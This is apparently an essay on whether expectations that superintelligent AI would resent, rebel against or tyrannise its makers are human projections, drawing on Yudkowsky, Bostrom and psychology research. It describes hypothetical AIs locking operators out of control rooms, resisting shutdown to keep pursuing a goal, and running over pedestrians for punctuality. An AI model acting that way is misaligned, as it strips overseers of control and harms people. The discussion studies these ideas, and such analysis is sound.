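# Resentment, Rebellion and Tyranny: Human Political Expectations about Superintelligent AI

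## The three expectations and the claim that they are human projections

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Novelists, film-makers, philosophers and engineers have long guessed how such a system would treat the people who built it, and many of their guesses borrow a plot from human politics. The AI starts out as a servant or a slave, comes to hate its position, rebels, and ends up ruling. This plot combines three expectations, resentment, rebellion and tyranny, which are easier to judge separately.

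Resentment is lasting anger at a wrong or at subjection, and it motivates retaliation even when this brings no further gain. Suppose a company keeps a superintelligent AI working on new drugs day and night without pay, and its managers overrule it whenever they dislike a result. The AI hates taking orders. Years later, when it runs the company's laboratories, it ruins the managers' careers out of resentment, although it gains nothing by doing so.

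Another AI runs a national power grid. It decides that humans have no right to command it, persuades other AI systems to join it, and locks its makers out of the control rooms. This is a rebellion, which here means resisting an authority because one rejects its right to rule. An AI that locked the operators out because it expected them to cause a blackout would also be resisting them, and might be just as hard to remove, but it would not be rebelling, because it would not dispute their right to command it.

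In the last story, the struggle is over and nobody can restrain the AI. It makes people build monuments to it and punishes them for minor rudeness, because it likes ruling. Tyranny, in the ordinary sense, is unchecked rule over others for the ruler's own benefit or pleasure.

### The argument from projection

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that expectations of this kind come from instincts that humans evolved for dealing with one another. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the work. Its preface sorts the stories Yudkowsky attributes to these instincts by the relationship they assume between humans and AIs. Writers who think of AIs as enemies worry about enslavement and revolution, those who think of them as allies worry about betrayal, and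 those who think of them as comrades wonder whether the affection will last.

He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and however far it advances after that. The term describes the AI's outward conduct and does not imply that programmers copy the human instinct for friendship into it. It also does not mean obedience, because the AI itself was meant to want to be Friendly, with no other underlying desires to suppress.

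The case against the three expectations is in chapter 4, "Beyond Anthropomorphism". Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something that may lack them. With its steps numbered, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans evolved to predict other humans. They make automatic assumptions about any mind they deal with, and those assumptions give accurate results for human minds.
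2. These instincts have no built-in limit to human minds. Humans were the only intelligent beings in the ancestral environment, so natural selection never had occasion to add one.
3. An AI need not share the adaptations that the instincts detect in people, such as anger at exploitation or the wish to replace a chief.
4. Therefore, when people expect a superintelligent AI to resent, rebel or tyrannise, their expectation is poor evidence about AI.

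A more recent version of the argument, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, explains why the error is so hard to notice. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A brain cannot simulate another brain neuron by neuron, so people predict others by imagining themselves in their place. This works to the extent that the two are alike. The supplement gives the example of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a beautiful woman. The illustrators presumably had no theory of why a giant insect would desire her. They imagined looking at her, found her attractive, and gave the alien their own reaction.

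People's expectation that an AI would rebel is evidence for rebellion only if they would be more likely to expect it in a world where AIs do rebel than in a world where they do not. If human instincts produce the expectation equally in both worlds, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the expectation should not change anyone's estimate of how likely rebellion is. The argument that the expectation is a human projection therefore cannot show that an AI would be docile, and it does not weaken reasons to expect rebellion that do not rest on instinct.

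The argument depends mostly on the premise that an AI need not share the human adaptations. Yudkowsky supported this premise with a rule he repeats throughout the work, that complex functional adaptations do not appear in source code by accident. An instinct such as retaliation is one of these adaptations, with many interacting parts that selection put together over a very long time.

This is convincing for code that programmers write. He mainly had in mind a "seed AI" of that kind, which programmers design with Friendliness as its one top-level goal and which then improves its own code. He also considered AIs that programmers breed by directed evolution, and replied that these would acquire a human instinct only if someone exactly duplicated the selection pressure behind it. He expected a seed AI to read widely on the internet and find countless hints that humans hit back, but to hold this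 as knowledge about humans. In a footnote, he granted that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the "punch back" answer from its memories of human literature, but he thought so crude a system might just as easily burst into tears.

Developers of present-day language models, by contrast, first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so the models pick up human patterns of speech and action before anyone has specified a goal. The premise still holds, since it claims only that an AI *need not* share human adaptations. But the comparison with palm trees is no longer enough to support it, because the training data for these models is full of human preferences.

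### Goals, and what intelligence does not settle

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve other goals. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. A commuter who loses the job no longer has that reason to open the door.

Yudkowsky calls the two kinds supergoals and subgoals, and gives an example. If a goal has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, then, all else being equal, the event inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the goal's desirability later drops to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35. If the event stops leading to the goal, it inherits no desirability from it.

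Resentment does not fade in this way. By definition, a resentful agent retaliates even when it has nothing more to gain, which means it has come to want to hurt the offender as an end in itself. Much the same is true of the rebel, who objects to the authority itself and not just to how it affects him, and of the tyrant who enjoys being obeyed. All three expectations are therefore predictions about an AI's final goals, or about something that works much like them.

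High intelligence would not by itself supply such goals if the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right. His orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If an AI's only final goal were to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, making it a thousand times more intelligent would help it count better, with finer instruments and better forecasts of the tides. It would not come to find the work degrading, because that requires a further motive, which greater skill at counting does not supply.

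Bostrom defines intelligence fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This lets him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI might understand that its makers were treating it unjustly, and that fully understanding an injustice might always bring some motive to resist it. He grants that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that a system could lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully and still be superb at planning, which is the ability people worry about. He admits some minor exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

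The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and a superintelligent AI that resents its position is one of them. The thesis implies that superintelligence does not necessarily lead to resentment, but it leaves open whether a particular AI will be resentful, which depends on how its makers produce it.

Bostrom illustrates this by comparing an AI with an alien. He assumes that an intelligent alien would be a biological creature that evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or its young. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group, care about its reputation and resent free-riders, who share in the benefits of a joint effort without contributing. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake, even slightly, so its motives could be much less human than the alien's.

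On this comparison, resentment is to be expected in creatures that evolved in social groups, whatever planet they come from, and intelligence has little to do with it. This is a thought experiment, and its claim about aliens extrapolates from life on one planet. Its claim about AI is again only that an AI "need not" resemble people, and Bostrom names a case in which one probably would. A faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

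### The motive and the deed

Whether an AI would have the human motive is a separate question from whether it would do the dangerous thing. In stories about machine revolts, the motive and the act go together because the machines kill out of hatred.

At least one real machine has shown hostile-looking behaviour without the feelings that drive it in people. Chess players call a move aggressive when, for instance, it threatens several of the opponent's pieces. IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play such moves, and people understand its program well enough to be sure that it had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* adds that a rising human player who suddenly lost those passions would be crippled, while Deep Blue played well without them because it used a different method, searching for winning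 moves. Chess has fixed rules and Deep Blue did nothing else, so this narrow case proves only that competent, hostile-looking behaviour is possible without such feelings.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its programmers have given it punctual journeys as a final goal, without the concern for people that makes punctuality worth having. The AI might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would still be an ordinary traffic controller with no hostility toward pedestrians, but it would never have considered that running people over is bad.

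Folklore contains both kinds of disaster. In tales of the djinn, the spirit resents being at a human's command and deliberately twists the wish, so that a man who asks for long life is turned into a tortoise. The golem, a made creature that follows instructions to the letter, may bear no malice and still dig a ditch ten miles long because nobody told it where to stop. Motive matters in practice, even when the damage would be the same, because the remedies differ. Better treatment might placate a djinn, but it would not change how a golem follows instructions.

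Yudkowsky insists that resentment and political rebellion are natural to evolved organisms and absurd in an AI. He still allows that an AI which failed to be Friendly might try to exterminate humanity, and he states that he is not arguing "that we have nothing to worry about". He objects that Hollywood has taught people to worry about the wrong things, so they pile up safeguards against betrayal, as they would with a human prisoner. He writes, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and the safeguards prepare for events that could only happen long after that failure.

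The recent supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, goes further. It rejects the claim that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, even though that claim would support the book's conclusion that superintelligence is likely to wipe out humanity. It also rejects the picture of a superintelligent golem that follows orders too literally, because an AI that predicts the world well enough will know exactly what its operators meant. The supplement instead expects the AI not to care, and human deaths to be a side effect of its actions or a step toward its goals.

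The forecast of indifference needs its own argument. Rejecting hatred as a likely motive because people merely projected it does not show that indifference is likely. The AI could instead be affectionate or obedient, or have motives that humans have no name for. The book's case for indifference rests on how developers train AI systems, and the argument from projection does not strengthen it.

An AI might behave as in the three opening stories for any of three reasons, and the argument from projection counts directly against only the first. First, it might have human-like motives, and so hate its managers, reject their authority or enjoy ruling them in much the sense that a person would. Second, it might have an ordinary goal, such as counting sand, and resist its makers or gather power because this helps it to count. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, and Omohundro (2008)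 had earlier described it as drives to protect oneself and acquire resources. Third, it might imitate human text, and act out a grievance because human writing is full of grievances.

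## How people come to read a powerful mind as a political actor

The argument from projection makes a claim about human psychology, which psychologists can test. If people instinctively expect machines to rebel, they presumably reach that expectation in stages. They notice signs that something is acting on its own, credit it with a mind, judge whether that mind ranks above or below others, and predict envy, revolt or abuse from its rank. There is good evidence for the first two stages and fair evidence for the third, though the latter comes from studies of infants watching cartoons. There is little evidence for the last stage, at least when the mind belongs to a machine.

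### Seeing a mind

People see a mind at work on very little evidence. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes that they had made with cardboard cut-outs. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely as geometry, although even she slipped and called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical one, a man is expecting a woman, who arrives with another man. The men fight, the couple escapes, and the first man breaks down his own walls in a rage.

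Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 people to interpret the cardboard shapes as persons, and asked what kind of person each one was. For the large triangle, 35 of them used at least one word from a group that includes "aggressive", "bully", "dominating" and "power-loving". For the small triangle, 17 used at least one expression from a group that includes "defiant", "resents being bullied" and "does not allow himself to submit". The count groups similar words together, so we can't tell from it how many viewers thought the large triangle was domineering and how many just thought it was bad-tempered. Still, some viewers described the large triangle as something like a tyrant and the small one as something like a rebel.

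Even viewers who thought the smaller shapes had teased the large triangle first tended to call him a bully. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way he fights, since he keeps hitting the small triangle until it stops moving. They also suspected that he looked strong mainly because he won, and less because he was bigger.

The experimenters had encouraged these interpretations. They told the second group to see the shapes as persons, and one of their questions, "Why did the two triangles fight?", presupposed a fight. When another 44 students watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One saw a prisoner slipping away from his executioner, another a husband and wife quarrelling over a child. People seem ready to see persons almost anywhere, but the story they see depends a good deal on what the shapes do. The students also presumably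 told these stories without believing them.

People do not humanise everything to the same degree. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain the variation in *On seeing human* (2007), which proposes three causes:

- *Elicited agent knowledge.* People anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the case.
- *Effectance motivation.* People want to explain and predict what goes on around them. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later book chapter, describes this as a desire for control, predictability and understanding.
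- *Sociality motivation.* People want company, and those who feel cut off from others are more likely to find it in nonhuman things.

The three psychologists discuss robots and computers as applications of the theory, but applying it to a superintelligent AI takes some extrapolation. The first factor is knowledge about humans, which eyes or a voice can be enough to bring to mind, according to *Are You Looking at Me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research. A chatbot that talks fluently in the first person provides much stronger cues than these, while a program that routes container ships provides almost none, even if it controls more of the economy. The theory therefore suggests that people will expect a rebellion from the chatbot more readily than from the shipping program, whichever is more dangerous.

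The wish to explain and predict should matter more as systems become harder to follow. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Users of a superintelligent AI would often be unable to foresee what it would do next, and would badly want to know. If the theory is right, they will rely on their knowledge of humans more than they do with machines they understand better, even though the AI may resemble humans less than those machines do.

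Loneliness probably has the opposite effect. Someone who wants company has little reason to imagine an enemy, so loneliness seems more likely to lead people to imagine an affectionate AI than a vengeful one. This fits the writers whom Yudkowsky described as thinking of AIs as comrades.

The theory addresses how much human character people attribute to something but doesn't specify which character. In *Social Cognition Unbound*, Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) mention wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes, and a fickle computer is very different from a rebellious one. They also say that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it responsible for its actions and think it deserves moral care. Someone who thinks an AI deserves moral care and knows that it works all night without pay can already see its situation as slavery. To expect a revolt, they also need some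 idea of how those who are treated badly respond.

### Judging who is above whom

Infants seem to have expectations about rank before they can talk. Researchers test this by measuring how long babies look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) reports five such experiments with 144 infants. In the first, 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months watched animations of a big block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth, crossing a platform in opposite directions. When both set out at once, they bumped into each other in the middle, and then one bowed down and slid out of the way. The infants looked at the final image for an average of 20.0 seconds when the big block had given way and 12.0 seconds when the small one had.

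A second experiment, with 64 infants, tested when this begins. Eight-month-olds showed no such difference, and nine-month-olds showed a marginal one. Ten-month-olds looked for an average of 21.7 seconds when the big block yielded and 14.4 when the small one did. At twelve to thirteen months, the averages were 29.0 and 18.0. The result at ten months barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.048, on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction).

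Babies might find a big falling block more interesting to look at, so the other three experiments removed the conflict but kept similar motion or a similar view. The difference disappeared when each block bowed alone on the stage, when it bowed behind the other's back, and when faceless blocks passed in front of one another. This makes it more likely that the infants were responding to the conflict. The expectation could still come from an inborn mechanism that matures at nine or ten months, or infants could learn it over those months from being much smaller than the people who pick them up.

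Expecting the larger character to win is also very different from expecting a revolt. *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018) came closer to studying the second expectation, using a cartoon about bedtime shown to 21-month-olds. Three characters are playing ball when a fourth arrives. In the leader version, the three bow to her and one gives her the ball. In the bully version, she hits each of them on the head with a stick and takes it. Later she comes back and says "Time for bed!", and the three go into a house. After she leaves, they either stay inside and close their eyes or go back out. In further versions, the researchers removed the headdress that made the leader look taller, replaced her with a friendly character who had no power, or had the bully stay and watch. Sixteen infants took part in each condition.

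| Who gives the order | Where she is afterwards | Looking time when the three disobey | Looking time when they obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader with large headdress | Gone | 43.5 s | 34.1 s |
| Bully with small headdress | Gone | 41.4 s | 45.1 s |
| Leader, bareheaded | Gone | 50.3 s | 36.4 s |
| Bully, bareheaded | Gone | 43.1 s | 45.0 s |
| Friendly character without power | Gone | 35.7 s | 42.5 s |
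| Bully | Still there | 44.0 s | 35.1 s |

The infants were surprised when the three disobeyed a leader's order, even though she had left. When a bully gave the order and left, they looked about equally long at obedience and disobedience. This could mean that they found both plausible or that they had not followed the events. But when the bully stayed (last row of the table), the infants expected obedience, so they had evidently understood that she was a bully. They also expected the three to ignore the friendly character, although everyone had got on well. This is hard to explain if infants merely expect people to obey those they like.

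On this evidence, children under two already distinguish power based on respect from power based on fear, and they are not surprised when subordinates ignore a bully who isn't watching. Ignoring her still falls short of rebellion, because the figures who go back outside may have no view on her right to give orders and may just want to play ball.

These groups of babies are small, and some findings of this type have not held up. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a joint replication by many laboratories, found evidence against the earlier result that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill. The replication did not test dominance, but it is a reason to want larger samples before relying heavily on groups of 16.

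### Watching for upstarts

None of these infant studies explains why people would fear a mind simply because it ranks high. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm offered a possible reason in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). According to teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, he wanted to explain why nomadic foragers who store little food are highly egalitarian, when apes and most settled farming societies are quite despotic. If humans have inherited a tendency to dominate, it is odd that it should disappear among foragers and reappear among farmers.

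Boehm argues that the tendency never went away. In a foraging band, the followers combine to dominate anyone who tries to lead too forcefully. Together they can stand up to a strong and ambitious man, even though no single member may be able to. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy and thought that a shared disapproval of bossiness guides it. The motive, as summarized in the notes, is "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated."

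For this to work, the band has to act before the upstart is too strong, so its members watch for early signs. According to *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022), a blog post on Boehm's account, these include boasting, failing to share and seeming to think oneself better than others. The band first teases the offender and, if that fails, shuns him and behaves as though he did not exist. The post quotes a forager who says his people always call a boastful hunter's meat worthless because "someday his pride will make him kill somebody." He predicts a killing from signs as small as bragging after a good hunt, and the person he suspects is unusually good at something useful.

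If people still carry this kind of vigilance, a superintelligent AI would probably set it off, because it would be better than everyone at nearly everything and its makers would advertise this. A dislike of dominant characters may start early. UCI News' *Infants 10 to 16 months old prefer those who yield in conflicts* reports an experiment in which two puppets blocked each other's path and the infants preferred the one that gave way. This is weak support, though, because infants could like the puppet that yields without fearing the other.

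Boehm's account does not show that natural selection made people alert to upstarts. He stresses in his 1993 paper that the members of egalitarian societies shape them deliberately, following a shared ethos, which parents could teach their children. An evolutionary explanation needs a further argument about how long bands have lived like this and what happened to people who failed to notice an upstart in time. The foragers anthropologists have observed may also be a poor guide to ancestral ones, since they are the groups that farmers and states had not displaced.

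Levelling may also explain less of the equality among foragers than Boehm's account suggests. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) attribute this relative equality to self-interest and six processes: pulling down people of high status, demanding a share of what someone has, pooling risks, building a reputation for generosity, deciding by consensus, and moving away. Someone who can walk to another camp, for example, has less need to keep the local strongman in check. The paper still treats levelling as real, so it weakens the case for a specialised instinct without removing it.

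The account also covers only part of what people expect of AI. It describes how equals and subordinates regard someone who is rising above them, which fits the fear that an AI will become a tyrant. The expectation that an AI will resent its position and rebel instead treats the machine as subordinate to its makers. The bedtime cartoon is a better model for that case because it concerns what people expect of subordinates.

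### From rank to predictions about AI

These findings suggest several predictions. If people sort an AI's relationship with its makers as the 21-month-olds sorted leaders and bullies, those who believe that only the threat of shutdown keeps the AI obedient should expect it to disobey as soon as nobody is watching. Those who believe that it respects its makers should expect it to keep behaving well. People who hear that the AI brags about its abilities should suspect it of wanting power, as the foragers suspected the hunter.

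Great ability alone might not be enough to make people expect an agent to win a conflict. Meng, Nakawake and colleagues (2021), in *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access*, showed infants of 12 to 16 months two animated characters who each crossed a valley to fetch a reward. One walked down and up again, and the other floated straight across. The two then competed for a single reward. Infants looked for 23.0 seconds when the walker won and 15.7 when the floater did, so they seem to have expected the floater to win. When the quicker character used a bridge instead of floating, infants looked for about as long whether the slower character won (15.9 seconds) or the quicker one did (16.7). Two similar experiments with a character that vanished and reappeared gave the same pattern.

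These results suggest that people might see an AI as a natural superior if it did things they had thought impossible, like the character that floated, but not if it only did office work faster, like the character with the bridge. This is weak evidence about AI, because one-year-olds watching a cartoon character defy gravity are not thinking about machines, and expecting someone to win a toy is different from expecting him to abuse the others.

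That caution applies to the whole argument. Heider and Simmel used cardboard shapes, the infants watched cartoons, and Boehm wrote about people. None of this work examined what people think an AI would do, or why it would do it. The step from judgements of rank to fear of a machine revolt is inferred from what people do in other settings, and it is the weakest part of the psychological case for projection.

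Surveys that ask how worried people are about AI don't show what they fear will happen, however many people answer. A "very worried" respondent might picture a vengeful slave, a system that locks its operators out to finish a task, or a dictator who owns the system. Offering a list of reasons is not much better, because an option like "AI might turn against us" suggests a motive to the respondent. Heider and Simmel's first instruction is a better model. Researchers could describe an AI, ask people to write down what happens next, and only then count how many of the stories contain a grievance.

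A stronger test would vary only the AI's social position. All participants would read about a system that runs a port, with the same abilities, the same goal, and nothing in its design that responds to insults. Some would read that its owners praise and consult it, and others that its owners insult it and threaten to delete it. If the second group expects more sabotage, people are applying rules about human subordinates to a system that was described as not following them. If both groups expect the same amount, their fear of AI must come from somewhere else.

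### Other places the expectation could come from

In her Los Angeles Times essay *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, offers an explanation that doesn't involve rank. People intuitively understand objects and agents by separate rules, she argues. A ball moves when something pushes it, while a person gets up from the couch because she wants something from the refrigerator. Deep down, people also feel that minds are separate from matter, even if they know that thinking happens in the brain. A thinking machine violates both intuitions. People cannot tolerate the clash for long, so they attribute an immaterial mind to the machine. This mixture of matter and mind frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a threat from the machine.

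She argues that this has little to do with computers because the stories are much older. Frankenstein's creature rebelled, and so, in her telling, did the golem. But the account explains dread better than it explains rebellion. A walking corpse mixes matter and mind as thoroughly as any robot, yet the zombies of horror films terrify people without disputing anyone's authority. The creatures that rebel may seem like disobedient servants simply because somebody made them to serve, in which case the explanation still depends on ideas about rank.

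Evolution might also have given people a different fear. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, an article in Quillette, proposes that people are wary of AI because their ancestors had good reason to be wary of strangers. Tracks in the dirt meant that outsiders were near, twenty sets of tracks were worse than one, and a sophisticated weapon was more alarming than a fishing pole. People similarly assume that aliens would cross the galaxy to plunder the Earth and that people become murderous when they turn into ghosts. On this account, an AI is frightening because it is capable and unfamiliar. How people treat it should make little difference to their fear, and they should feel much safer with a system they have used for years.

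People might also have learned to expect machine revolts. Berent lists *I, Robot*, the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix* as products of a deep intuition, but many viewers may have got the idea from them. People who know some history can also reach a similar expectation by analogy, because enslaved people have revolted and conquerors with better weapons have treated the conquered terribly. If learning is the main source, the expectation should be stronger in people who have seen more of these films, and it should take other forms where the popular stories about machines are different. Separating learning from instinct will be difficult, because audiences may keep choosing stories that suit their instincts. The most informative subjects would be young children who know what a robot is but have not yet met a rebellious one in a story.

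Finally, some people expect an AI to resist its makers because an argument has persuaded them. They may think that a system whose only goal is to count sand would prevent its own shutdown, since it can't count when it is switched off. Their forecast should not depend on whether the makers treat the AI kindly, but it should change if the AI has a different goal or no means of resisting. Their description of what would happen should include little anger.

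Small changes to the description in the port experiment could separate several of these explanations. If people apply political intuitions to the AI, it should matter whether the AI is insulted. On Berent's account, it should matter more whether the AI seems to have a mind of its own. On the outsider account, it should matter more whether the AI comes from a familiar company or an unknown one. If people reason from the AI's goal, changing that goal should change their response. Several of these explanations probably apply to most people. For example, someone who first got the idea from *The Terminator* may later have found an argument for it.

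### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if such experiments fully supported Yudkowsky, and showed that people expect machine revolts because of instincts about human rank, they would not show that there will be no revolt. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Berent avoids it and grants that nothing in her account proves a robot rebellion impossible. She calls the scenario improbable on other grounds, chiefly that the AI of the time was not very good. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, still answered a request for restaurants other than McDonald's with a list of McDonald's. This was a fair point at the time, but AI has since improved, so it is no longer much of a reason for calm.

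*Irrational AI-nxiety* comes closer to the fallacy. It describes the worries of very smart people as paranoia and as a cognitive bias produced by evolved psychology, a diagnosis that would fit equally well whether they were right or wrong. The article also makes separate arguments that deserve an answer on their merits. One is that intelligence does not bring aggression with it, since a panda is far smarter than a wasp but less aggressive. This counts against the idea that a clever machine must be hostile, but not against the sand-counter, which is not hostile. Another is that people will breed AI to serve them, as they bred dogs. That assumes developers can choose an AI's temperament about as reliably as breeders chose a dog's, which is a large assumption about systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

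Knowing where a belief comes from is still useful, because it can show that someone's only reason for holding it is an instinct that would produce the same belief whatever AIs were really like. The same goes for reassuring beliefs, such as the expectation that AI will be like a loyal dog. People who expect this are also reasoning from a creature they know, and their comfort is no better evidence than fear is.

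The Quillette article contains a good, if not entirely intended, example of how explaining a fear differs from showing whether it is justified. Visitors' palms sweat on the glass catwalk over the Grand Canyon, although they are perfectly safe, because human minds evolved in a world without safe glass catwalks. But we know the catwalk is safe because engineers have worked out how much weight the glass can bear. If the floor were badly cracked, visitors' palms would sweat for the same evolutionary reason, and they would be right to get off.

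## Resentment and rebellion: what they do in evolved minds, and whether an AI would have them

Several evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection favoured anger and revenge because they made other people treat the angry person better. This could explain why someone might spend years getting even with a former boss, losing time, money and sleep, even though none of it undoes what the boss did. If they are right, human resentment evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced, and an AI with a different history would have it only if something else produced it.

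### What anger does for people

In *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) tested eleven predictions of the recalibrational theory of anger. According to this theory, people get angry when they infer that someone is putting too little weight on their welfare. Anger then makes them bargain, by threatening to hurt the offender or to stop helping him, until he recalibrates and gives their welfare more weight.

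*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) expresses this weight as a number, the welfare tradeoff ratio. It is the lowest ratio of one's own gain to the other person's loss at which one will still take the gain. If Ann's ratio towards Ben is 1/2, she will take a gain of 1 that causes him a loss of 2, but not a gain of 4 that causes him a loss of 9, because 4/9 is less than 1/2. Her ratio towards a close friend may be near 1. Her ratio towards an enemy can be negative, which means she would accept a loss to hurt him. Ben gets angry when Ann's behaviour reveals a lower ratio than he feels entitled to.

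The same damage can therefore cause fury or hardly any anger. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger*, a web page from the research centre that Tooby and Cosmides directed, gives the example of a ruined silk scarf. If a friend grabs the scarf to stop her child from bleeding to death, its owner will feel little or no anger. If the friend is too lazy to reach for a napkin and wipes ketchup off her face with it, the owner will probably be furious, because the friend has shown that she hardly cares about the owner's loss.

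Sell, Sznycer and colleagues tested such cases in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In all six places, people judged that anger would be stronger when the harm to the victim was large, when the offender gained little, and when he knew whom he was harming. The second result is surprising if anger is mainly about inequality, because a larger gain for the offender leaves the two people more unequal. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, repeated the experiment with 225 Brazilians and found the same pattern, with moderate to large effects. The participants responded to written scenarios, so the evidence is better on how people understand anger than on how they act when someone harms them. People in all these places might also have learned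 the rules from experience.

If anger is a way of bargaining, people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. In their 2009 study, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found that stronger men and more attractive women were more prone to anger, felt entitled to better treatment and got their way more often in conflicts. Stronger men also thought more highly of force as a way to settle disputes. In UC Santa Barbara's press release, *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, Sell pointed out that they could have learned this from winning fights, so the researchers also asked about military force. A man's own strength doesn't affect how well an army does overseas, yet stronger men favoured using the army more than weaker men did. Tooby's explanation is that ancestral conflicts involved a handful of men, so one man's strength could decide whether his side won.

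These are correlations, and something else about strong men could explain their politics. The participants were American college students, according to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, a paper by another team. That paper also reports that among Aka hunter-gatherers, people with more upper body strength had a reputation for anger, and people with a reputation for anger also had one for violence.

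The findings fit poorly with the usual story of a machine revolt, in which the AI becomes resentful because it is downtrodden. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology takes them as evidence against theories that attribute anger mainly to frustration, bad treatment or a desire for equity, and predicts that anything that increases people's bargaining power will make them angrier and more demanding. A superintelligent AI would have enormous bargaining power, so if it had the human anger system, it would take offence easily. Every upgrade would increase what it felt entitled to, so kind treatment that had once satisfied it might later offend it.

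McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that the desire for revenge, which they say plays a part in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide, evolved as a deterrent. When a victim hits back, the aggressor and anyone who sees or hears about it learn that this person retaliates. But the avenger can also lose a useful friend, so they propose that people have a second system, forgiveness, which holds revenge back when the relationship is worth keeping. A sincere apology usually ends anger even without compensation, which makes sense if the purpose of the anger was to change the offender's attitude.

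An angry person has to estimate how much others value him, compare this with what he expects, signal displeasure, judge his own strength and notice when the offender has given in. The need for so many abilities supports Yudkowsky's premise that retaliation is a complex adaptation.

### The AI that someone punches in the nose

To show how much of this evolved psychology people take for granted, Yudkowsky imagines someone punching a young AI in the nose. A human would punch back, or would need self-restraint not to. The AI, which has no such reflex, notices that something unexpected and bad has happened, and might conclude only that it should avoid standing in the same place again.

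If the AI knows a little more about people, it can work out that the attacker wanted to damage it and deliberately aimed at its nose. Moving would not help, since she would aim at its new position. The AI could try to block the punch, change her mind or find out why she wanted to hurt it. Yudkowsky imagines it asking whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should occasionally punch itself in the nose. When a programmer explains that the punch served no such purpose, the AI politely asks the attacker to change her goals so that she no longer wants this outcome. Yudkowsky compares hitting her back to changing one's shirt in response to a fire alarm. It would not be an obvious solution, because it would damage a human, which the AI has no reason to want.

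His other example is an AI that controls a city's traffic. It needs 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion, and a man who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The AI can predict that this will make its predictions worse. It has much less reason to think that the man was attacking *it*, since he might have been targeting its memory or the city's traffic. Its programmers modify it all the time, and it welcomes the changes because they make it better at managing traffic.

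To see the man as an enemy, the AI would first need a category that covers its memory, code and plans and corresponds to what the man thinks of as "the AI". It would also have to understand that someone who hates it will obstruct whatever it tries to do, simply because it is the one trying. Yudkowsky thinks it might get this idea from chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other. He thinks humans don't need the analogy because they grow up seeing themselves and everyone else as players in a social game.

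Even an AI that understood hostility would need a reason to retaliate. It might have read about Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Yudkowsky says this would be enough to suggest the idea of punching back, but not to justify it. Whether retaliation helps depends on how attackers respond to the prospect of it. He expects that an AI that hit a human would get into far more trouble than it was worth, because onlookers would want the AI destroyed.

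The AI in these stories would not stay innocent, because an AI beyond the human level would, as Yudkowsky says, know all about friendship, hostility and revenge. But someone can understand why people hit back without wanting to do it, just as an anthropologist can explain a blood feud in detail without feeling any urge to join in.

### Retaliating by instinct, by calculation and for its own sake

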